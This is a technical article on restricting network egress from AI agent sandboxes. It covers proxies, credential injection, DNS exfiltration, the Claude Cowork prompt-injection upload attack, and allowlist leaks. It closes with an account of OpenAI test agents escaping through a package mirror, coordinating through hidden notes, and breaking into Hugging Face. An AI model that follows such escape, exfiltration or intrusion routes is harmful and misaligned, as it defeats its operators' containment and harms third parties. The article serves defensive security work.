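The check in step 5 prevents a program from asking for a tunnel to one site and then naming another site on the same machines. Some newer software encrypts the ClientHello, and Ghosh's proxy refuses those connections because it cannot read the name.

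If a domain name is not on the allowlist, the proxy waits up to two minutes for a person to approve the connection. It looks up the IP address only after approval, because the lookup itself could carry data to the domain's DNS servers.

In Ghosh's tests, a complete system passed all 13 scripted checks, which included attempts to contact an unlisted site and the metadata endpoint. No capable agent has yet tried to find a way out of the system, and Ghosh did not measure the proxy's speed.

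In Zarov and colleagues' setup, the proxy refuses a request with an error that gives the reason, so that the agent's tools fail at once instead of waiting for a reply.

### What decryption reveals

*AgentBouncer* (2026), a system that checks the actions of coding agents, permits connections only to loopback addresses and the proxy, which then applies the more detailed rules. It uses the proxy because a firewall alone cannot distinguish installing a package from sending data to an attacker. At the operating system level, both are connections to some address on port 443.

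| Information | Firewall | Proxy without decryption | Proxy with decryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address and port | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Domain name | No | Yes, from the CONNECT request and ClientHello | Yes |
| Method and path | No | No | Yes |
| Account or key in use | No | No | Yes |
| Content of the request and reply | No | No | Yes |

The GET-only rule for docs.python.org in the example policy therefore works only if the proxy decrypts that site's traffic.

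In an attack on Claude Cowork, a malicious file led Claude to upload a user's files to Anthropic's own API with the attacker's key, which put them in the attacker's account. Cowork's proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the domain. Anthropic added a decrypting proxy that passes requests to its API only if they carry the session token issued to the Cowork VM. This proxy runs inside the VM, so an agent with root access there might be able to avoid it.

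Anthropic says the hypervisor and other widely used isolation software were dependable, but the proxy it wrote itself failed.

### What decryption costs

Programs reject the proxy's certificates unless they trust the certificate authority (CA) that signed them. Many programming languages and tools keep their own lists of trusted CAs. simedw has to set five environment variables to cover the common ones, and missing one causes errors. An agent may respond by turning off certificate checks, and simedw warns that it can start doing the same in the code it writes.

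Some programs fail even with correct settings. A program that uses certificate pinning accepts only particular certificates, so it rejects the proxy's. Ghosh's proxy also supports only an older version of HTTP on connections it decrypts.

A decrypting proxy can read everything that passes through it, including passwords and source code. It also holds a key that lets it impersonate websites to the sandbox. An attacker who takes over the proxy can do both. Ghosh reduces this risk by giving each VM its own CA, valid only for the sites for which the proxy holds a secret. By default, the proxy decrypts HTTPS traffic only to those sites.

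The system in *Steerability via constraints* (2026) avoids these drawbacks by not decrypting traffic. The kernel on the underlying machine forces traffic through a proxy, which checks the CONNECT request and the server name. Its designers accept less control than rules on methods and paths would give, so that the proxy never handles the content.

Gopalakrishna tried to get both benefits by reading each request inside the sandbox just before the program's TLS library encrypts it. In tests, three programs with different TLS software each sent a harmless request and then one containing a secret over the same connection. An early version missed the secret every time because it checked only the start of the connection, but a later version that checked every write stopped it in all three cases. This method can restrain a manipulated agent that uses ordinary software, but hostile code can include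 its own encryption. The system is meant to block any connection whose contents it cannot read, though Gopalakrishna acknowledges that hostile code could show it a harmless decoy.

A sensible compromise for most agent hosts is to decrypt traffic only for sites where the policy limits methods or accounts, or where the proxy must add a secret.

### Name-aware policies in Kubernetes

A Kubernetes cluster can enforce some domain rules without sending traffic through a proxy. The standard NetworkPolicy matches only IP addresses, but some network plugins add name-aware policies. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives an example for Cilium, an open-source plugin, that selects every pod labelled as an agent and allows three destinations:

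- the cluster's DNS service, on port 53;
- the gateway through which the agent calls its tools, on port 8080;
- the model's API, by its full domain name, on port 443.

When the pod looks up the model API's name, Cilium reads the reply and allows connections to the addresses in it. All other connections fail, including those to addresses the pod never looked up. Cilium enforces the policy on the node, so even an agent with root in the pod cannot change it unless the pod is privileged or has permission to edit policies.

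The policy needs no certificates or proxy settings, and it covers every program in the pod. But the final check still compares addresses, so, like an ordinary address rule, it can't separate an allowed site from others at the same address. It also can't distinguish methods, paths or accounts. The example lets the pod look up any name, so DNS queries could still carry data out.

Support differs between cloud providers, according to *Containing the Autonomous Operator*.

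| Kubernetes service | Name-aware policies | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Google's GKE | Built in | Requires a particular network system (Dataplane V2); at most 50 addresses for each name |
| Microsoft's AKS | Built in | Paid extra; requires Cilium; may slow down above about 1,000 requests a second per pod |
| Amazon's EKS | Not in its own network plugin | Needs Cilium or an egress proxy |

These entries describe the three services as of late 2026. Their behavior can vary by region and version, so an administrator should check the current documentation. On all three, a private connection to the model's API lets the administrator write the rule for a private address instead of a public one.

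The framework restricts code-execution sandboxes more than the agents themselves. The sandboxes normally have no outside access, and a task that needs the internet must go through an inspecting proxy and get a person's approval. The design is supported by reasoning about possible attacks, but not by measurements of how well it stops them or how much it slows an agent.

### A network stack for each sandbox

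The AI company Reflection had to control many more sandboxes while training its Beam model, which made more than 100 million attempts at training tasks over four weeks. According to the *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026), open network access could have let agents harm outside systems, overload them with requests or cheat on their tasks.

Each sandbox has its own component that receives its network packets. The component contains a user-space network stack, an ordinary program that does the network processing an operating-system kernel would normally do. Reflection took the stack from gVisor, a system for isolating containers. The component acts as the endpoint of each connection from the sandbox and, if the policy allows it, opens a new one on the sandbox's behalf, so the sandbox's own packets never travel further.

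The decision can depend on the destination, the protocol, earlier DNS lookups and, where necessary, the server's TLS identity. Permitted traffic then goes through a CONNECT tunnel to an egress service that all sandboxes in the cluster share. The tunnel carries the sandbox's identity and policy details, so the service can record which sandbox made each request.

The component processes all the sandbox's traffic, so a program can't bypass it by ignoring its proxy settings, as it could with an optional proxy. It works the same way for containers and VMs, which helped Reflection when some tasks failed under gVisor's isolation and had to move to small VMs.

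The shared service also caches web content and can redirect package downloads to internal mirrors or to snapshots of a registry. A snapshot can restrict an agent to the package versions available on a given date, which a simple allowlist cannot do.

Reflection still had to install its CA certificate in the sandboxes' system and language-specific trust stores and configure common package managers to use it. Programs with their own trust stores needed extra work, and programs with strict certificate pinning did not work when their traffic was decrypted.

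The design suits organisations that run thousands of sandboxes, but a failure in the shared service could interrupt every sandbox in the cluster. Reflection does not report how often agents tried to get past the controls or whether any succeeded.

### A design for one computer

A developer with one laptop can build a simpler version from standard software. INNOQ's *I sandboxed my coding agents. Now I control their network* describes a coding agent in a Linux VM on a Mac. The Squid proxy runs on the Mac and accepts only CONNECT requests to port 443 at allowlisted domains, without decrypting the traffic. Proxy variables in the VM direct ordinary programs to Squid, and a packet filter in the VM blocks nearly all other outbound traffic.

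The allowlist has only 12 entries and rarely needs changing. The agent's web search is off, so the agent mostly contacts model providers and package registries. The developer uses a chatbot in a separate browser for research that needs web search, and the chatbot has little access to private data there.

The packet filter is the weak part because it runs inside the VM. INNOQ warns that only root should be able to edit the filter's rules. But the developer's tests also start Docker containers, and an account that can use Docker in its usual configuration can often get root on the machine that runs Docker. Docker's rootless mode reduces this risk. A packet filter on the Mac would be safer still.

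The rules also disappeared when the VM restarted. The developer added a service to reload them and a flashing warning in the command prompt if it fails. The VM stays online after a failure because cutting off its network also cut off the developer's access. An unattended agent could then use the open network until someone saw the warning. A filter on the Mac could block everything except the developer's connection and the proxy. The VM's rules allow DNS requests to any server, which INNOQ plans to tighten.

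### Credentials the agent never holds

An agent often needs a secret, such as an API key, to use a permitted service. If the key is in the sandbox, any code there can read it and perhaps send it elsewhere. With credential injection, the egress proxy keeps the real secret and adds it to permitted requests after they leave the sandbox.

In Ghosh's system, an administrator can bind a GitHub token to one site, api.github.com, and one header. The VM receives a random placeholder instead of the token. When the agent sends the placeholder to that site in that header, the proxy replaces it with the real token. If the placeholder appears anywhere else in traffic the proxy can read, the proxy blocks the request. It also removes the real token from replies, in case the service repeats it. The placeholder can still leave through a connection the proxy does not decrypt, but it is useless to anyone who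 receives it.

Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) compares this with two alternatives. An ordinary API token in the sandbox is the simplest, but the operator has to trust the sandbox not to leak it. A workload identity token lets the agent obtain very short-lived credentials, but many services do not accept such tokens. Cloudflare favours an injecting proxy, which it sells. The proxy can inject a different secret for each sandbox, and the operator can change the rules while the sandbox is running.

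With injection, an agent never holds the key, so it cannot disclose it. *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of securing agents in healthcare, reports an audit that found 12 API keys in a startup file the agents could read. The fix moved the keys to a separate container beside each agent, which makes the agent's authenticated requests. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tested a commercial vault that works similarly. The agent completed its requests, and neither it nor unrelated sites received a reusable credential.

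The agent can still misuse a secret it does not hold. If the GitHub token permits changes to a repository, a manipulated agent can send a harmful change through the proxy, which will add the token as usual. The remedy is to give the token few permissions and restrict the requests that can use it. For example, simedw's proxy can allow reading from public repositories while blocking writes to private ones. Limiting the number of requests can also stop an agent from running up a large bill.

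Credential injection does not stop an attacker from supplying a different key, as happened with Claude Cowork. The proxy must also reject credentials that the operator did not issue.

The proxy has to identify the sandbox that sends each request. simedw gives every run a short-lived proxy token. The agent can read this token, so the token should work only from that sandbox and only for that run's permissions. Cowork similarly gives its VM a limited session token and keeps the user's main credentials on the host. An administrator can revoke the session token without affecting the user's other access.

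Putting secrets in the proxy makes errors in its code more serious. Ghosh tested the system's components with many malformed inputs and found nine faults, six of them in the egress proxy. The worst could have sent a real secret to the wrong site while the log recorded only the permitted one. Ghosh fixed all nine, but other proxies of this kind are likely to have similar faults.

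## Data leaving through DNS and permitted domains

An agent on the example VM could still send the company's source code to an outsider without breaking a rule. It could put the code into DNS lookups, which most cloud firewall rules don't apply to, or upload it to an attacker's account at a service on the allowlist.

### How a lookup carries data

A resolver is a server that finds the address for a name on a program's behalf. When a program looks up a name in an unfamiliar domain, the request travels in four steps.

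1. The program sends the name to the resolver, which the cloud provider usually runs.
2. The resolver has no stored answer, so it asks other DNS servers which server is responsible for the domain.
3. It sends the full name to that server, which the domain's owner controls.
4. The server replies with an address, and the resolver passes the reply to the program.

The owner can record every name that arrives in step 3, including any data the program put in the part before the domain. This works even if the program never connects to the address in the reply. The agent host contacts only the resolver, so a host with no route to the internet can still leak data this way. Replies can carry information back, so an outsider can also use DNS to send commands to code on the host.

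Sending data out through DNS is slow. The part of a domain name between two dots holds at most 63 characters, so a large file takes many lookups, but a password or an access key may fit in one.

### Firewall rules and the provider's resolver

Default-deny rules block queries to external DNS servers because those queries are ordinary outbound traffic, but they usually don't block queries to the cloud provider's own resolver. AWS's *How to Get Started with Amazon Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall* explains that security groups, network access control lists and the separate AWS Network Firewall don't block requests to Amazon's resolver.

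On Google Cloud, the default resolver is the metadata server, and customers' firewall rules never apply to it. According to the consultancy Xebia, it queries public DNS servers by default. Azure also exempts its resolver by default, but customers can block it with a rule that names the AzurePlatformDNS tag.

| Cloud | Default resolver | Do ordinary firewall rules cover it? | Where to restrict it |
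|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Route 53 Resolver | No | Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall |
| Google Cloud | The metadata server, 169.254.169.254 | No | The network's DNS settings |
| Azure | 168.63.129.16 | Only a rule that names the DNS tag | That rule, or a firewall inside the VM |

In the example network, the company moved its egress proxy to a separate VM and gave the agent VM's security group a single outbound rule, for the proxy. If the network runs on AWS, the agent VM can still send queries for any name to Amazon's resolver.

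### AgentCore's Sandbox mode

Researchers found the same gap in a product that AWS sold as isolated. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a service for running AI agents, and its Code Interpreter executes code written by a model. Each session runs in a small VM. Customers choose between Public mode, which has internet access; VPC mode, which connects the interpreter to the customer's own virtual network; and Sandbox mode, which AWS originally advertised as "complete isolation with no external access".

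BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) reports that a web request from the sandbox failed, as expected, but the DNS lookup before it reached the researchers' server. After AWS asked for a fuller demonstration, the researchers used only DNS to run commands in the interpreter and read the output.

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the flaw independently. Its first clue came when the interpreter's metadata endpoint returned an address for uploading logs to S3, Amazon's file storage service. Uploading to S3 requires looking up its domain name, so the team tested whether the sandbox could look up other names too. The lookups worked, and a test string reached a DNS server the team controlled.

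An attacker first needs to run code in the interpreter, which is designed to run scripts the model writes. Instructions planted in a spreadsheet could influence those scripts. BeyondTrust also notes that the interpreter includes more than 270 third-party packages, any of which could become malicious.

The damage depended on the interpreter's role. Without a role, hostile code could leak only data in its own session, such as a file the user had uploaded. The default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read every S3 bucket (a named store of files) in the account and had full access to the account's DynamoDB databases and stored secrets. In the demonstration, the researchers used a role to list buckets and extract mock customer records and API keys.

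Customers could easily assign the interpreter an excessive role because it can use roles meant for other AgentCore components, which need different permissions. Unit 42 found that customers also attached powerful roles because they trusted the sandbox. They would never have given these roles to an interpreter in Public mode, so their trust made a failure of isolation more harmful.

### AWS's response

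AWS received BeyondTrust's report on 1 September 2025 and reproduced the problem within three days. It deployed a fix on 1 November but rolled it back that month, and in December it decided to change the documentation instead. When BeyondTrust published in March 2026, AWS stated that its services were "operating as expected". It explained that DNS was on so that S3 would work, and that customers who needed complete isolation could use VPC mode. By then, AWS had changed the documentation to describe "limited external network access".

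That explanation accounts for lookups of S3's names but not of every other name. AWS had also given the problem a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, which is high for intended behaviour. It closed the channel on 15 April 2026, a month after publication. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* confirms that S3's names still resolved in Sandbox mode afterwards but Google's did not. The later wording in AWS's *Resource management* mentions access to S3 but no longer DNS.

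VPC mode took more work to secure than its description suggested. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* (Gebala, 2026) tested all three modes on 26 April. The VPC-mode interpreter ran in a network with no route to the internet, and its connections to outside addresses timed out, but it could still resolve google.com through DNS. Gebala did not run a server to collect data, so the test showed an open path rather than an actual leak. Unit 42 had already sent data along the same kind of path.

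Gebala then added a DNS allowlist for only names under amazonaws.com, and the outside lookups failed. AWS had recommended such a filter to VPC-mode customers worried about DNS. Anyone who moved from Sandbox to VPC mode after April without adding the filter would have reopened the channel that AWS had just closed.

### Restricting DNS

The most complete remedy is to give the sandbox no resolver and let the egress proxy look up names. Like Ghosh's proxy, it has to check each name against the allowlist before looking it up. A VM with no network card, or a network namespace whose only exit is the proxy, has no resolver unless the operator supplies one. Programs that have to look up names themselves fail in such a sandbox.

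An ordinary cloud VM can usually still reach the provider's resolver, so the operator has to restrict which queries the resolver answers. On AWS, Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall does this by comparing each query with ordered lists of domains. AWS's *How Resolver DNS Firewall works* describes several details that affect an agent host.

- If no rule matches, the resolver answers as normal. An allowlist therefore needs a final rule that blocks every other name.
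- The filter checks names only. It does not block connections to IP addresses, and it covers only queries that pass through the network's own resolver, so the host still needs default-deny rules for other traffic.
- A permitted name may redirect to another name, for instance at a content delivery network. By default the filter checks the whole chain, so a permitted site can fail until the administrator adds the other names or tells the filter to trust redirections.
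- If the filter itself stops responding, the resolver blocks queries. Customers can reverse this setting, but on an agent host they should leave it alone.

AWS attaches the filter to a whole virtual network. In the example, an allowlist short enough for the coding agent would also apply to the database servers and everything else in 10.20.0.0/16, which is another reason to give agents their own network. If the proxy is in the same network, the list would also have to include the public names it looks up.

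A wildcard in a DNS allowlist is safe only if outsiders cannot run DNS servers for names under it. Gebala's wildcard entry for amazonaws.com meets this condition because Amazon answers those lookups, but the same wildcard would be far too broad as a rule for which connections to allow.

Detection is a weaker option. AWS sells rules that detect DNS tunnelling, the use of lookups to carry data, but customers have to accept either more missed attacks or more false alarms. A program that leaks one short key in a single lookup gives these rules very little to detect.

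After a leak, DNS query logs can show which data left and where it went. They are most useful on a host whose programs should send all their traffic through the proxy, because any direct query from that host for an outside name should trigger an alert, however ordinary the name looks.

### Storage that every customer shares

Closing DNS did not fully isolate AgentCore's sandbox, because S3 remained open and all of Amazon's customers share that service. Sonrai Security found that code in Sandbox mode could read from and write to buckets owned by other organisations. The researcher used this access to build another two-way channel, and found this trivial compared with building the DNS version.

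Gebala had suspected such a route but expected it to work only if the interpreter's role had permission for the attacker's bucket, and concluded that the defence was a narrower role. But Sonrai's tests showed that the interpreter needed no role, because a bucket's owner can open it to the public or issue web addresses that contain their own temporary permission. A narrower role still limits which of the company's files hostile code can read, but it does not stop the code from sending out the data it has.

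Sonrai does not call this a vulnerability because AWS had documented the access to S3. AWS also can't know which buckets a customer needs, and restricting access now could break legitimate work. In VPC mode, a customer can restrict access by sending S3 traffic through a private endpoint whose policy permits only named buckets.

### The Claude Cowork case

The upload attack on Claude Cowork used a similar weakness. Cowork needed access to Anthropic's API, which stores each uploaded file in the account whose key accompanies the request.

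PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Cowork. In its demonstration, a user connected a folder of confidential property documents and uploaded a file presented as a guide to analysing them. Hidden text in the file led Claude to upload a loan estimate using the attacker's key, without anyone having to approve it. The main test used Claude Haiku, but the stronger Opus 4.5 also sent out customer records in a separate test.

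Security researcher Johann Rehberger had warned Anthropic three months earlier. His *Claude Pirate*, published on Embrace The Red, describes the same upload from the code interpreter in Claude's chat product. The default network setting was called "Package managers only", but the first domain on its allowlist was Anthropic's API. Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October 2025, and Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope. Five days later it acknowledged the mistake, but according to PromptArmor the flaw was still there when Cowork came out.

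Rehberger had proposed that the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic eventually did this for Cowork, with the decrypting proxy that accepts only the VM's own session token. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material. Anthropic put the proxy inside the VM because Cowork requests looked the same to its servers as any other customer's, so the legitimate key could be identified only inside the VM.

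That account, from May 2026, is about a VM on the user's own computer. According to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), Cowork's sandbox has run on Anthropic's infrastructure by default since July, although existing desktop deployments can still run it locally.

Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant" than as a destination. Adding a domain permits everything the service behind it can do, for any account. Considering those capabilities is a useful test for a proposed entry, because an administrator who asks only whether a company is trustworthy will approve its domain, as Anthropic did with its own.

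### Other permitted domains that leaked

Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* collects similar failures in other products. Some involve lists of sites a browser may load images from, rather than firewall rules, but the weakness is the same.

- The email assistant Superhuman permitted images from docs.google.com. Google Forms, at that domain, stores data that arrives in a GET request, so loading an "image" could submit the contents of private emails to an attacker's form.
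- The browser tool in Antigravity, Google's coding product, had a default allowlist that included webhook.site, a service whose purpose is to record incoming requests for whoever set up the page.
- Salesforce's list still contained a domain that had expired. Researchers registered it and received customer data.

An administrator could have found the second and third problems by reviewing the list. The Superhuman problem is harder to find that way, because few people would expect a document site to save data sent in a read request.

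### Remedies for shared domains

An account restriction lets the agent use a service only through the organisation's own account. Cowork's proxy enforces this by checking the credential, and an S3 endpoint policy does so by checking the bucket. Checking credentials is not enough for a service that accepts anonymous uploads, because there may be no credential to reject. A public bucket or a web form needs a rule that limits where within the service the agent can send data.

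A proxy that filters by method and path can block a model vendor's upload path if the agent needs only the model's replies. It cannot stop data from leaving in the URL of a permitted GET request.

The company can copy packages or documentation to a read-only internal mirror, so the agent reads them without contacting the outside service. The company should make the copies before the agent needs them, because a mirror that fetches missing items on request passes the names the agent asks for to an outside server, much as a DNS resolver does.

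Proxy-held credentials protect the company's key but do not stop an upload made with the attacker's.

| Remedy | Upload to an attacker's account | Data in the address of a GET request | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account restriction | Blocked, if the rule also covers anonymous uploads | Blocked only where the request has to name an approved account or store | Decryption, or a private endpoint |
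| Method and path rules | Blocked, if the agent doesn't need the upload function | Passes if the path is permitted | Decryption, and upkeep when the service changes |
| Read-only mirror with stored copies | Blocked | Reaches only the company's server | Storage, and material that goes out of date |
| Proxy-held credentials alone | Passes with the attacker's key | Passes | A proxy that holds secrets |

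For the example network, the company should keep its package mirror, restrict the model API to its own account, and filter DNS.

### Whether a useful allowlist can exclude exfiltration

Sceptics of egress control have a good deal of evidence. Package registries, code hosts and storage services all accept uploads from the public, and an agent needs some of them to do much work. Embrace The Red expects other domains on Claude's default list to permit similar leaks. After the AgentCore disclosure, Ram Varadarajan, head of the security company Acalvio, argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* that perimeter controls are inherently insufficient for agents that execute code.

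Even a read-only tool may leak data. Claude's web-fetching tool could not visit URLs that Claude composed itself, which prevented Claude from adding private data to them. But the tool could follow links in pages it had already fetched. Willison recounts that Ayush Paul built a site that led Claude to spell out information through the links it chose, revealing a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following links in fetched pages.

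Data can also leave later, from another machine. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its user without approval, and when the user opened the message, loading its images could send data to an outside site. An allowlist on the agent host would not have stopped this, because the host sent only a permitted message to the user's own mailbox.

Each of these attacks depended on a destination whose records the attacker could read: a domain's DNS server, a storage bucket, an API account, a web form or a website. If an allowlist contains no such destination, the agent has nowhere to send data where an outsider can collect it. AWS closed AgentCore's DNS channel with a perimeter control, which counts against Varadarajan's general claim. Willison also thinks that removing the means of sending data out is generally the easiest way to prevent this kind of theft, because a defence that stops 99% of injected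 instructions still lets 1% through.

A tighter list of permitted domains also reduces how much data can leave. Rehberger's method could send 30 megabytes at once, while Paul's site collected a few words, letter by letter. A few words are still enough to leak a password or key, so limiting capacity is much better at protecting larger data, such as a code repository.

The four-rule policy can come close to preventing exfiltration once the company adds the DNS filter and the account restriction. The agent could then reach only an internal mirror, the company's own account with its model vendor, and a documentation site whose logs an attacker would have to break in to read. The 205-domain list in *Permission Denied* cannot provide similar protection because it includes storage that any customer, including an attacker, can rent. An agent that needs such a list should not have access to secrets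 or customer records while it can also read text from untrusted sources.

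## Permitted services as routes to other networks

The four-rule policy lets the coding agent contact its package mirror, which has network access of its own. If the agent can take over the mirror or make it send requests on the agent's behalf, the agent gains that access too. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left a restricted network this way and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

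### Transitive reach as a graph

An administrator can work out an agent host's direct and transitive reach by drawing the network as a graph, with a point for each system and an arrow from each system to every other system it can open a connection to.

1. Mark every system the agent host can contact. This is its direct reach.
2. For each marked system, ask whether it could forward a request or whether an attacker could take it over.
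3. If either is possible, mark every system its own arrows lead to.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing new to mark.

Let D(x) be the set of systems x can connect to, and let h be the agent host. The marked set M starts as D(h). Each round adds D(s) for every system s in M that could forward requests or be compromised. The transitive reach is the set of systems in the final M that are not in D(h).

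An attacker usually gains less access by having a permitted service forward requests than by taking the service over. The service can forward only the kinds of requests its software can make, often just web requests, so a database with its own protocol may stay out of reach. An attacker who takes over the service can use any connection its firewall rules allow, along with its passwords and cloud role.

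Network diagrams often omit the links created by stolen credentials and shared storage. A stolen credential adds a route if it grants access to a cloud API or a VPN. Shared storage links systems that cannot connect to each other directly, because one agent can leave a file on a server for another agent to read.

Step 2 is the hard one because nobody can list a program's undiscovered flaws. If an agent is good at finding them, it is safest to assume that it could compromise every service it can contact. This worst case doesn't predict what will happen, but it is useful for comparing designs.

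### The example network with an open mirror

Suppose the company's mirror is a package proxy, a server that fetches a library from a public registry on first request and keeps a copy. The administrator gave the package proxy unrestricted internet access because the registries' addresses change. The agent VM can contact only the egress proxy, which applies the four rules.

The first round marks the egress proxy and, through it, the mirror, the model API and the documentation site. If the mirror can forward requests to any address, the second round marks the whole internet, the mirror's own metadata endpoint, the services on its loopback address, and any internal web service that accepts connections from the mirror. The egress proxy would refuse the agent's requests to these destinations, but the mirror's requests don't pass through it. The agent can therefore send the company's source code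 to any website even though all four rules still work.

| Mirror's outbound access | If the mirror forwards requests | If the agent takes over the mirror |
|---|---|---|
| Any address | The internet and internal web services | The same over any protocol, with the mirror's credentials |
| Only the registries it serves | Those registries | Those registries, where the agent could publish data as a package |
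| None, because administrators load the packages | Only services on the mirror itself | The mirror, its files and its credentials |

In each design, an agent that controls the mirror could also alter the libraries that other machines install from it.

The agent host can also reach the egress proxy directly, and the proxy needs internet access, so that connection has to stay. The company can keep the proxy's software small, assign no cloud role to its VM, and block its access to every internal system except the mirror.

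### What OpenAI intended

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, on models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI (2026) first described the test environment as "highly isolated", with network access limited to installing packages through a proxy.

OpenAI's August technical report describes the design more fully. Each run had its own container with tools such as a shell, Python and a package installer. OpenAI controlled the network separately from the container, and the rules varied by workload. Some workloads could load web pages through a service called WebCache. Agents got software through Artifactory, a JFrog package proxy that OpenAI hosted itself, so containers did not have to contact public registries directly.

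The design resembles the example network with an open mirror. Artifactory could connect to the internet. Many workloads also shared one Artifactory credential, which let agents write files as well as download packages.

### The first relay and two alerts

On 8 May, an agent in a training run could not finish a spreadsheet task without files from the internet. It tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch them through server-side request forgery. On 12 May, another agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so the server carried messages between sandboxes that were supposed to be separate. The agents exchanged these notes using the shared credential, without exploiting a software flaw.

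The relay first worked on 26 May, when Artifactory sent a request to an outside host on an agent's behalf. The same day, agents with access to WebCache created a Hugging Face repository using tokens that other people had exposed online. They then set up a small web proxy on Hugging Face's hosting service and sent a search request through it. WebCache had therefore passed on requests that created things on an outside site, which a cache for reading web pages doesn't need to do. Around this time, an internal OpenAI team noticed the message board and the disallowed internet access.

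On 12 June, an agent made Artifactory send a request to its own loopback address. The agents went from forwarding requests through Artifactory to taking it over on 26 June, when they used a privilege-escalation flaw to give the shared credential administrator rights. By 29 June they were running their own code on the server.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a search for open services, across the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. This was probably OpenAI's best chance to prevent the intrusion two weeks later, because the responders had already identified the agents and the permitted service they were misusing.

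The agents' heavy use brought Artifactory down late on 4 July. An alert the next day led responders to an unauthorised administrator account and plugins that could run commands. They took the server offline and rebuilt it. OpenAI also removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable paths, and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. It told JFrog about the flaw on 6 July and resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

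OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders of the July response did not know how significant the message board was. One team had seen internet access in May, and other staff had seen the network activity in June, but the July response dealt mainly with a compromised server. None of the fixes OpenAI lists limited where Artifactory itself could connect.

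### Internet access from 8 July

The rebuilt server blocked three early attempts to reach outside addresses. But an agent reached a public bug-tracking site through it just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the server came back online. Agents also restarted the message board by creating folders whose names contained the messages.

On 9 July, an agent gained root on the VM that ran its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound firewall blocked the connection despite the agent's root access, as expected from the earlier comparison of enforcement points. The agent then got around the block by connecting through Artifactory, which was a permitted service.

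GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) reports that the escape took about an hour. OpenAI's report, published two weeks later, shows a much longer process. Agents had first tried to use Artifactory as a relay in early May, and the model that drove the intrusion had trained while the message board and the relay were working, so defenders had weeks to notice and respond.

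The agents were looking for solutions to test tasks they could not solve. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

The agents' first outside base was a container at Modal, a cloud company. A Modal customer was running an application that required no login, which Fortune (2026) calls an "unsecured, user-hosted public endpoint". The agents gained root in that customer's container, though Modal's platform was not compromised. This gave them a machine that OpenAI's network rules did not cover. They also passed data through public paste sites, a screenshot service and an account on a service for storing software packages.

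### From one worker to several clusters

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the attack from the victim's side. Its summary covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July and is reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 of these actions on 11 July, the day the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems.

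The container at Modal had no direct network path to Hugging Face's clusters, so the agents got in through an ordinary public function, dataset uploads. Hugging Face opens uploaded datasets on machines called workers. The agents had found 14 users' credentials, all with permission to upload, in a public dataset. The rest of the intrusion depended on what a worker could reach.

1. Early on 11 July, a file-disclosure flaw made a worker return its own settings, including production credentials. That afternoon, a template-injection flaw let an agent run commands on a worker. Agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.
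2. A script on the compromised workers collected temporary credentials for the node's role from the instance metadata endpoint.
3. One agent used Kubernetes tokens and access to the kubelet to enter a privileged workload, and from there gained root on the node.
4. Shortly before midnight, an agent used a worker's token to read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. With it, the agent listed about 54 Kubernetes destinations. Early on 12 July, agents created a pod with full access to its host machine in another connected cluster.
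5. The secrets they found included a key for the company's VPN. On the evening of 12 July, agents joined the Modal container to the VPN, which let them download private source code that network rules had protected.

The agents went from running code on one worker to administrator or host-level access in several clusters in under 13 hours.

Another agent used a node's temporary credentials from the metadata endpoint to read information about that node and its pod, but the cluster denied its requests for secrets and wider listings. The access management tool's secret did far more damage because it worked across clusters. Blocking the workers' access to the metadata endpoint would have prevented step 2 but probably not step 4, which relied on a different credential.

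The VPN key was similarly broad. Tailscale (2026), whose product Hugging Face used for its VPN, reports that the agents read a store of 136 secrets, including a reusable key for adding automated test machines to the network. They used it to enrol 181 machines, each with the full access of a test machine. Tailscale recommends short-lived identities issued by the cloud platform, a feature it sells. If the customer configures them carefully, a machine elsewhere cannot use them. A one-use key would also have prevented most of the enrolments.

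A permitted service also carried the agents' commands. A script on each worker checked a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds for new instructions and uploaded its results to the same dataset. Reading datasets is the workers' job, so a default-deny policy would presumably have allowed those reads. If the workers' normal work did not require writing to public datasets, a rule against such writes might have blocked the uploads. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* also lists paste sites and a request-capture service among the command channels, and an ordinary allowlist could have blocked those.

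### Detection and containment

Hugging Face found the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts and connect related ones. The company closed the two flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected nodes and replaced the stolen credentials. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, it did not know which model was responsible. The attack ran over a weekend. One of the company's improvements was to alert a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that earlier alerts reached people too slowly.

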